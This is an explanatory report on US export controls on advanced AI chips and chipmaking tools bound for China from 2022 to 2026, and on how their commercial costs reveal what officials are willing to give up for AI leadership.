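# US Chip Export Controls on China and the Commercial Cost of AI Leadership

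## How chip export controls work and what counts as a cost

An export control is a rule that forbids selling a listed item abroad, or to a listed buyer, without government permission. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants permission.

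Supporters of the controls argue that leadership in AI matters so much to national security that the country should accept commercial losses for it. The history of the controls offers a way to estimate how much loss the US government will accept, because restricting exports means giving up sales, while making the argument does not. That estimate requires some knowledge of the chip industry, how licenses work, and which losses to count.

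### Who can cut off supply

AI chips are processors specialized for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The leading designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

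High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading US AI chips by the end of 2025.

TSMC and the memory companies depend in turn on the toolmakers, the companies that make chipmaking equipment. TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025), a market summary, names the five largest as ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their machines build a chip layer by layer: one deposits a film of material on a silicon wafer, another prints a pattern on it with light, another etches the pattern into the film. The printing step, lithography, sets the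 limit on how small the features can be. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* explains the limit with a standard formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ reflects improvements in the process. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features, so extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print the finest layers in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength and need several exposures for the same layer, which adds masks and process steps and lowers the share of working chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. A chipmaker can still make fairly advanced chips without them. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that China's SMIC reportedly used DUV equipment to make seven-nanometer chips for Huawei phones.

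Chip plants cannot skip a step, so a country that dominates one type of machine can block the whole process. In 2024, Dutch suppliers had 79% of the lithography market and Japanese suppliers had 17%, while US companies had 61% of the market for deposition tools and 59% for dry etching tools, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Chinese companies had 7% of the deposition market, 11% of the dry etching market and almost none of the lithography market. The United States cannot close all of China's routes to these tools alone, so it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their tool controls with its own.

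### Licenses, lists and foreign-made goods

An export control requires the seller to apply to BIS for a license. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application with support from the intelligence agencies. "Export controls are not export bans," according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a summary of its licensing for China.

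An application's chances depend heavily on the review standard. Officials refuse nearly all applications under a presumption of denial, but judge each one on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved a group of chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and kept the presumption for stronger chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. Where refusal is nearly certain, many sellers never apply, so the value of refused licenses understates the sales that a rule prevents. The value of approved licenses overstates actual trade, because a license generally lasts four years and sellers leave a substantial number partly unused.

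Where the buyer is headquartered can matter more than where the chips are going. CSET read the 2023 rules to mean that BIS would probably refuse a license to send an Nvidia H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would probably approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a license to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

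Other controls apply to named buyers. Exporters need a license to supply foreign organizations on the Entity List, even with goods that anyone else in China could buy freely. The number of Chinese organizations on the list rose from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023. The requirement applies to any deal involving a listed organization, even as an intermediary, and BIS tells exporters that it usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Huawei and SMIC were large exceptions, because officials reviewed many of their applications case by case. Partly for that reason, officials approved 2,641 of the 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese organizations from 2018 to 2023. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion and the rest about $545 billion, so officials approved two-thirds of the applications but only 38% of their total value.

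Controls on goods leaving American soil would do little about chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. In the version that applies to Huawei and certain other listed companies, set out in BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a foreign-made item needs a license if it meets two conditions:

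- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product.
- The seller knows that a designated company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something the company makes or buys.

The rule covers testing equipment and unfinished wafers. Few advanced plants fall outside it because American firms hold so much of the tool market. The controls are broad enough that BIS has approved licenses for exercise equipment and office furniture bound for Huawei. In 2024 BIS extended the rule again, which, together with new limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), brought South Korean firms operating in China under the controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

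### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number that separates restricted chips from ordinary ones. Since 2023 the main one has been total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second (multiplying two numbers and adding a third). The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which was the main threshold in the 2023 rule. A chip that performs 150 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths,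 the highest result counts.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimeters. This lets it restrict smaller but modern chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, but a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be very useful for running trained models. Nvidia's H20, which the company weakened to fit the 2023 rules for China, was such a chip. The January 2026 rule covered memory speed as well. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, including HBM, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

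### Five kinds of cost

Forgone revenue is the sales a company would have made without the rule. It differs from a fall in sales, because Chinese customers might have bought less or switched to domestic suppliers even without the rule. Nobody can observe it directly, so every figure for it rests on a guess about what would have happened. Shareholders bear most of this cost, and the company's suppliers bear some. Forgone revenue also overstates the company's loss, because the company avoids the cost of making the products it doesn't sell. ASML had a gross margin of 52.8% in 2025, so about €47 of every €100 in sales went on the cost of the goods and services sold.

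A company takes a write-down when it can no longer sell inventory at the value in its accounts. It lowers that value and charges the difference against profit. Chips designed to comply with US rules on exports to China are especially exposed to this risk, since customers elsewhere can buy better ones. Shareholders bear the loss in a single quarter, though the company may recover part of it if the government later permits the sale.

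Lost market share appears more slowly. Customers who cannot rely on an American supplier help a local one improve, and may not return when the rule is lifted. China's share of the market for tools that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, according to CSET, and the US share fell by seven percentage points between 2019 and 2024. CSET considers it almost certain that the controls added to demand for Chinese tools. But Beijing was subsidizing its toolmakers years before October 2022, so the controls can't be blamed for the whole shift. Future shareholders and employees bear the cost of lost market share.

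Any of these losses may lead to lower research budgets. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, about 14% of its net sales of €32.7 billion. If it kept to that ratio, losing €1 billion of sales would cut research spending by about €140 million. But a company can instead borrow or return less money to shareholders, so a fall in sales is not by itself evidence of a fall in research. Cuts to research also hurt customers and the government. BIS describes private innovation as the foundation of the American security advantage, and says it weighs the risk of eroding US industry when it assesses exports.

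China has answered US controls with its own restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. These restrictions impose costs on manufacturers that need those materials, including those that may have nothing to do with chips, and these costs don't appear in the accounts of Nvidia or ASML.

### Why scarcity shrinks the loss

For a single company over a short period, a simple sum captures most of the direct damage:

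net loss = forgone China profit − profit on the same supply sold to other buyers + write-downs

Suppose a designer plans to sell 100 chips to China. Each costs $10 to make and sells for $20. The US government bans the sales after the company has finished ten chips, which nobody else wants. The company can still use the factory capacity and memory reserved for the other 90 to make chips for other buyers, or cancel those orders without a penalty. Buyers elsewhere might take only nine more chips if they already have nearly all they want, but they will take 90 more if chips are scarce worldwide.

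| | Chips plentiful | Chips scarce |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forgone China profit | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit on the same supply sold to other buyers | $90 | $900 |
| Write-downs | $100 | $100 |
| Net loss | $1,010 | $200 |

The company could report $2,000 of lost Chinese sales in both cases, but its net loss is five times larger in one than in the other. The net loss includes the write-down because the company has already paid for the ten finished chips, so it loses that money as well as the profit it expected. If the other buyers were willing to pay $23 per chip, the profit on 90 chips would be $1,170 and the ban would leave the company slightly better off.

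The HBM market has been much like the scarce case. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls effectively closed that market. In the second half of 2025, four American designers used nearly all of the world's HBM supply, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described all three major makers as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. Some parts of a chip are scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the same four designers used over 90% of HBM and advanced packaging (the joining of memory to processor) by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. How much a company recovers therefore depends on whether other buyers are short of the particular supply it frees.

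When chips are scarce, a sale to China can also leave fewer for American buyers. The January 2026 rule required exporters to certify that their Chinese sales would not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from it. That condition makes sense only if Chinese and American buyers compete for the same chips.

The formula leaves out market share, research and retaliation, which take longer to appear and may be larger. It also needs figures from the right period. Nvidia's fiscal years are easy to misread because the company names each one after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in late January 2026 and ends in January 2027. The first quarter runs roughly from February to April, so an April 2025 rule affects the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

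### What keeping or dropping a rule reveals

If officials keep a rule that they know to be costly, they presumably think its benefit is worth the cost. Economists call this revealed preference. In symbols, officials keep a rule when

B > w × C

where B is the benefit they expect, C is the cost they expect, and w is the weight they give to a dollar of that cost. A costly rule that survives puts a floor under B, which is why the controls can say more about official priorities than speeches do.

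The floor may be low, because companies, not officials, bear most of C. If officials count a dollar of Nvidia's losses as ten cents, then keeping a rule that costs the company $10 billion shows only that they value the benefit at more than $1 billion. They probably give retaliation more weight than lost chip sales, since it hurts more industries and more voters. A government might keep a rule despite years of complaints from one company, then relax it within weeks when car factories run short of magnets.

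C is also the cost that officials expected, which may be far from the actual cost. If they adopted a rule believing it would cost little, that is weak evidence that they would accept a high cost. Decisions to renew or tighten a rule after companies have reported their losses are better evidence, though officials may still be working from rough figures. BIS issued the January 2026 rule without public comment and without an analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, the law on assessing what rules cost small businesses, because neither requirement applied.

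Dropping a rule is harder to interpret. Officials may have decided that the cost was too high, or they may have come to doubt the benefit. Since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider whether foreign suppliers offer a comparable good before restricting an American one, because a ban achieves little if they do. An official who believed that Huawei's chips had caught up could drop a control on Nvidia's chips and still care just as much about AI leadership. A rule that stays in place doesn't always reflect a current judgment either. The committee that runs the Entity List adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to a Federal Register notice, so a single department can keep a company on the list after all the others have decided to remove it.

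## The controls from October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued four major sets of chip controls between October 2022 and January 2025, and the Dutch and Japanese governments added controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. Each US rule stopped some sales and allowed others. If a company can comply with a rule by changing one specification, the rule costs it less than a ban would, so it is weaker evidence of how much loss officials would accept.

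### October 2022: chips, factories and people

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced license requirements for AI chips bound for China, for goods bound for advanced Chinese chip factories, and for work by Americans that helped those factories. According to the Federal Register text, a chip needed a license if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was 4,800 or more. BIS later turned this measure into TPP.
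- It could exchange data with other chips (apart from memory) at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition reflected how developers train large AI models. They spread the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another, so a slow link slows the whole group. The new chip control did not cover a chip that fell below either limit, unless the seller knew it would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

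For factories, the test was what they made. Almost any American product needed a license if the seller knew that it would help produce chips at a plant in China making one of the following:

- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, or with three-dimensional transistors
- flash memory with 128 layers or more
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of feature size, of 18 nanometers or less

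Plants that made only older chips could keep buying most American tools. Only 11 kinds of equipment, all for depositing materials on wafers, needed a license for any Chinese plant. BIS also restricted parts for Chinese companies building their own chipmaking tools.

The bar on support by "US persons", which include American citizens and companies, covered even shipping or servicing goods with no American content if they would help an advanced Chinese plant. An American engineer could no longer maintain a foreign-made machine at such a plant without a license.

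In 2022, BIS justified the rule mainly on military grounds, and the stakes of AI were only part of its case. It cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, as well as nuclear weapons modeling, missile design and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS based the bar on US persons on the risk of weapons of mass destruction, because the law specifically provides for controls on Americans' activities involving nuclear explosives and missiles.

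BIS treated foreign companies' plants in China more leniently than Chinese-owned plants. License applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, but BIS reviewed applications case by case if the plant's owner had its headquarters in the United States or in one of two groups of friendly countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan. BIS also gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year authorizations to keep supplying their Chinese plants, and in October 2023 it made the authorizations for Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended. Until April 2023, a temporary license let many foreign companies continue having restricted chips assembled and tested in China for customers elsewhere.

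BIS acknowledged that the rule might disrupt companies' business involving China, particularly their supply chains, but it published no estimate of lost sales. It estimated only the paperwork burden: about 1,700 more license applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or roughly 830 hours. Officials may have had a private estimate of the commercial cost, but the published rule is not evidence that they knowingly accepted a large cost.

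### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 chip only just met the two conditions. It scored 4,992 on the processing measure and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. This was an A100 with the same processing speed but a chip-to-chip link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so it didn't cover the A800.

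Nvidia did the same with its next generation in 2023. The H100 was about three times as fast as the A100, and its link ran at 900 gigabytes per second. The Chinese version, the H800, kept the H100's speed on the arithmetic used in AI, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

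The slower links were a manageable handicap in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to reduce the time chips spent waiting for one another. In 2023, BIS concluded that some chips below its 2022 limits were nearly comparable to restricted chips for training AI models.

It is hard to tell whether BIS meant to leave this opening. In the Federal Register text of the 2023 rule, it described its original approach as "calibrated" and wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with trade. But it also cited the need to prevent "technical workarounds", and it closed this one after about a year. Officials chose to limit the commercial cost if the opening was deliberate, but they may have been willing to accept a larger cost than the rule imposed if it was a mistake.

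### Dutch and Japanese tool controls

The October 2022 rule put American toolmakers at a disadvantage. A Chinese plant that could no longer buy an American machine might buy a Japanese or Dutch one, as long as no American was involved. BIS later told commenters that it shared their concern about controls that only the United States imposed. Dutch and Japanese controls would spread the commercial cost more evenly.

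On July 23, 2023, Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch government followed on September 1 with a license requirement for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and for some deposition equipment. It had already kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Neither government named China in its rule.

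These controls left two gaps. Chinese chipmakers had months of warning in which to order equipment, and ASML could still sell its somewhat older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also make advanced chips. BIS dealt with the older machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issued alongside the new chip rule that October. American parts normally bring a foreign product sold to China under US jurisdiction only if they make up more than 25% of its value. BIS lowered that threshold to zero for these machines when the buyer was a Chinese plant making advanced chips, but plants making older chips could still buy them.

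The same rule eased the bar on US persons for Americans working for companies based in the United States or friendly countries, so an American employee of ASML could again do work that Dutch law allowed. In September 2024, the Dutch government took over the licensing of the two older models.

### October 2023: closing the workaround

BIS announced the revised chip rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition altogether, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and used TPP and performance density (TPP divided by chip area) instead. For data-center chips bound for China, the new thresholds worked as follows:

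| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---:|---:|
| License, with a presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License, with a presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS's summary of the changes describes the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds". For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each together exceed 4,800. If each chip has an area of 280 square millimeters, its density is about 6.1 and the seller needs a license that BIS will probably refuse. Spreading the same performance over 600 square millimeters lowers the density to 2.8, and the rule no longer covers the chip. But the chip needs more than twice as much silicon for the same work, so a large cluster of them would be expensive.

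The notice procedure gave BIS and other agencies 25 days to object to a sale. It covered chips in the middle range and powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as the fastest gaming cards. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 needed neither a license nor a notice under the rule. BIS was trying to separate chips for training large AI systems from consumer products, and this distinction let companies keep much of their ordinary business in China.

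BIS also acted on reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It required a license to supply restricted chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. It also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. For many of these countries, it presumed approval unless the buyer had a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers that owned the chips. BIS asked the public how it should regulate that business but made no decision.

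By this point, AI had become more central to the official reasoning. BIS wrote that frontier AI models could improve weapons design, military planning and cyberattacks, and said the new thresholds were meant to ensure that it controlled chips for AI training.

### The H20

Most of the rule took effect on November 17, 2023, but BIS ordered Nvidia to comply in October. Nvidia then designed the H20. In its earlier redesigns, the company had kept its chips' processing speed and slowed the link between them. For the H20, it reduced processing speed and kept the link fast, because the new rule limited processing but did not limit the link.

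The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications, except TPP and density, which are calculated from those specifications. They are for the versions built for large servers and, for the A100 and A800, the versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
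| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |

The H20 fell just short of every threshold. Its TPP was 32 points below the start of the middle range, and its density was below 3.2, the level at which the rule covered chips with a TPP over 1,600. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a license or a notice.

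The H20 had about 15% of the H100's processing speed, which made it a poor chip for training large models, but it was much better at running them. To produce each new word, or piece of a word, for a single user, a chip typically has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second allows at most 57 readings a second, compared with 48 on the H100. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, so processing speed matters more and the H20's advantage doesn't always hold. Still, Nvidia could offer Chinese customers a useful product until the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025.

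### How BIS answered complaints about cost

In the 2023 rule, BIS replied to 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. These replies are the agency's fullest statement on commercial cost in this period. One commenter pointed out that American companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which keeps them ahead of foreign competitors. Others warned that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones, that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, or that China would retaliate.

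BIS accepted much of this. It agreed that trade with China was important and that Chinese suppliers might gain an opening, though it said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China didn't make itself. It also conceded that the rules might have side effects in the market for older chips. But it wrote that concerns about the consequences of controls "cannot deter BIS from taking actions to protect U.S. national security".

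One commenter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". BIS did not estimate the impact in its answer, but said it would invite public input for its annual report to Congress.

The tightening of October 2023 is better evidence of officials' priorities than the original rule. After hearing from industry about the costs, BIS restricted two products that Nvidia was already selling in China. Even so, it didn't try to end the trade. It said it preferred focused controls to broad ones to avoid harming civilian trade, and the H20 shows how much business this approach could leave in place.

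### December 2024: memory and more tools

BIS issued its next large package on December 2, 2024, dealing mostly with China's ability to make its own AI chips. It added 140 organizations to the Entity List and placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The equipment included tools for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning. BIS also removed three companies from a program that lets approved plants in China receive certain goods without individual licenses.

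The package extended the controls to HBM, which a Chinese designer such as Huawei could previously buy from South Korea and attach to a processor made in China. BIS restricted HBM that delivered more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of its area, a threshold low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. The restriction didn't apply to HBM that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, if the product's main function was processing. A Chinese company could therefore still buy an H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of HBM.

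The timing also left room for sales, because companies had until December 31 to comply with the HBM control. In 2023, BIS had defended acting quickly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. The four-week delay in 2024 gave HBM buyers a smaller opportunity to do the same.

The main gap in the tool controls was production outside the United States. American toolmakers have plants in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and foreign companies make tools using American technology. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes two new foreign direct product rules in the package, which extend US jurisdiction to such goods. One covered specified tools bound for China, and the other covered a wider range of goods for particular Chinese companies on the Entity List. BIS applied the second rule to 16 entries.

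BIS's new tool rules exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The exemption spared companies there a second set of licenses and rewarded governments that had their own controls, but it also meant an American toolmaker could face a stricter rule than a foreign competitor selling to the same plant. Exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. BIS also left CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, off the Entity List, so toolmakers could still supply its less advanced production without the additional license that a listing would have required.

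### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. For the first time, BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This control covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

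The rule sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, faced few limits on chips for their own use.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to a presumption of denial.
- Most other countries each had a ceiling of 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

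A buyer in the last group could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could seek approval to build data centers abroad that were exempt from the ceilings, if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in allied countries.

The ceilings addressed the routes that the 2023 rule had left partly open. Smugglers can pass chips through third countries, and Chinese companies can rent chips there, so BIS limited how many chips those countries could have. The ceilings were also a way to keep the largest AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The commercial cost would have fallen mainly on sales to buyers outside China, such as those in India and the Persian Gulf. The rule did not change the TPP thresholds for China, so Nvidia could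 go on selling the H20 there.

When BIS published the rule, it gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On May 13, two days before that deadline, BIS announced under the Trump administration that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

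The decision to drop the Diffusion Rule shows that commercial and diplomatic harm could outweigh the case for a control when the buyers were mostly in friendly or neutral countries. It is poor evidence that officials had become less willing to accept losses in China. They had restricted the H20 only a month earlier, and on the day they dropped the rule, BIS warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls.

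## Four readings of what the controls show

By the end of May 2025, US officials had tightened the controls on China three times since the first rule and abandoned another rule that mainly affected other countries. They then eased some restrictions and added others. In July 2025, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. BIS eased its policy on the more powerful H200 in January 2026, then issued new restrictions in November.

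Four explanations of this record compete. The formula for when officials keep a rule helps to tell them apart, once retaliation has a term of its own:

B > w × C + R

As before, B is the expected benefit, C is the expected cost to companies, and w is the weight officials give to that cost. R is the harm officials expect from Chinese retaliation.

- If the United States has accepted real costs for AI leadership, B is large enough to outweigh heavy losses.
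- If influence decides, w rises when the company losing money has access to the president.
- If selling chips is itself the way to lead, B is small or even negative for many chips, and officials should drop those rules whatever they cost.
- If Beijing sets the limit, R matters much more than company losses.

More than one of these readings can be true. Officials might restrict chipmaking tools to protect the American lead and still relax a chip rule to obtain magnets.

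### Accepting losses for a larger lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, stated the goal most clearly on September 16, 2022, three weeks before BIS announced its first chip controls. The government had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, where the country needed "as large of a lead as possible."

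The change had large commercial implications. Under a sliding scale, companies can sell China an older chip each time a new American generation comes out, so they always have something fairly recent to offer. A fixed limit prevents more sales as American chips improve, because the gap between the best chips and those allowed for sale to China grows. The H100's TPP was about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, and a successor twice as fast would be at 6.6 times. A version weakened to fit the rule would look steadily worse beside Chinese chips.

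"As large as possible" also sets no limit on the cost. Sullivan did not mention lost sales, though he promised that industry could give its views and that the government would tailor its measures to security concerns. He presented export controls as one part of a strategy that included $52 billion for the American chip industry under the CHIPS Act. The strategy covered AI as part of computing, which he named along with biotechnology and clean energy as the most important families of technology. The speech shows a commitment to technological leadership in general more clearly than a judgment about what leadership in AI is worth.

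Supporters have since spoken more directly about cost. On April 2, 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools and press allies to adopt the same limits. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, endorsed the bill in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). He wrote that the country had long borne the "economic and political costs" of the controls while foreign suppliers took advantage. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, credited American leadership in AI and quantum computing to the tool controls.

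These supporters think the costs were worth paying, but they also want others to pay a larger share. In their announcement, the senators promise to end American companies' competitive disadvantage. Their bill would do this partly by stopping Dutch and Japanese sales. It would still cost American toolmakers some business, because it would restrict sales to every plant run by five Chinese chipmakers, including plants that make only older chips.

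The best evidence for this reading is that much of the original policy has survived. The Biden administration wrote the rules, and the Trump administration has kept the main ones, including the license requirements for the most powerful chips and for advanced tools. Both acted against the advice of companies with a lot of money at stake.

But a rule can survive because nobody has revised it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that BIS updated its controls every year under Biden but made no substantive update to the tool controls after December 2024. Companies look for ways around a rule as soon as it appears, so a rule that stays the same for years gradually restricts less, and officials need less and less commitment to keep it.

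If officials are willing to accept commercial losses for a larger lead, we would expect them to keep the rules after companies report heavy losses, and to close gaps in them even when that means more lost sales. We would expect them to relax a control only when they learn that it no longer protects the lead. Allowing sales of a chip they still considered dangerous in return for money or an unrelated concession would count against this reading.

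The October 2023 tightening fits these predictions, but the January 2026 rule is hard to reconcile with them. The rule opened case-by-case review to chips with more than four times the TPP of the main 2023 threshold, so BIS was no longer pursuing the largest possible lead, though it had not given up on keeping some lead.

### Access to the president

Critics of the revenue-sharing deal drew a harsher conclusion. In City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut*, Deborah Elms of the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, said, "You either have a national security problem or you don't." A payment to the US government would not change whether the H20 could strengthen China's military, and if the chip could not, there was no security reason to ban it in April 2025.

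Analysts at Bernstein estimated that Nvidia could sell 1.5 million H20s in China in 2025 for about $23 billion. The government's share would be about $3.5 billion, or $2,300 per chip.

Elms's choice is too stark if the H20 posed a small risk. Governments tax, rather than ban, many products that do some harm, and an official could believe that $2,300 was enough to compensate for the risk from one more chip. But anyone who defends the deal this way accepts that the government traded some security for money, which is much of what the critics allege.

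Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP had found another inconsistency before the deal became public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had defended the H20's return by saying that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the Democrats replied that the administration had misled the public either when it imposed the control in April or when it lifted it (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Huawei was unlikely to have closed a meaningful gap in three months, but officials could have changed their view of the same facts without lying either time.

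Both criticisms suggest that something other than a fixed view of security drove the policy, but neither shows that it was access to the president. As evidence of access, critics point to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. According to City AM, the reversal followed lobbying by Huang, and the Commerce Department began issuing licenses two days after he met President Trump in August 2025. Eyal (2026), in *Who are the winners and losers from the Jensen Huang affair*, calls Huang's political connections "priceless" and describes how he could visit the Oval Office and, within days, board Air Force One on its way to a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping.

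If access matters this much, two companies with similar losses should get different treatment when only one can reach the president. Policy should also tighten when a well-connected executive loses influence. It would count against this reading if companies without access got relief, or if a company with access was refused it.

The revenue-sharing deal is an awkward case because AMD received the same terms as Nvidia. AMD may have benefited from Huang's efforts, since a rule based on chip performance is hard to relax for one company alone. Huang also didn't get everything he wanted. In August 2025 he called sales of Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, "a real possibility" in China (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). Five months later, BIS eased its policy for the older H200 but not for stronger chips.

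Huang's departure was a more direct test. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that he resigned on November 12, 2026, after revelations of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and that US intelligence suspects the executive of spying for China. Four days after he resigned, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips in other countries. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule the latest sign that the Huang saga was influencing policy.

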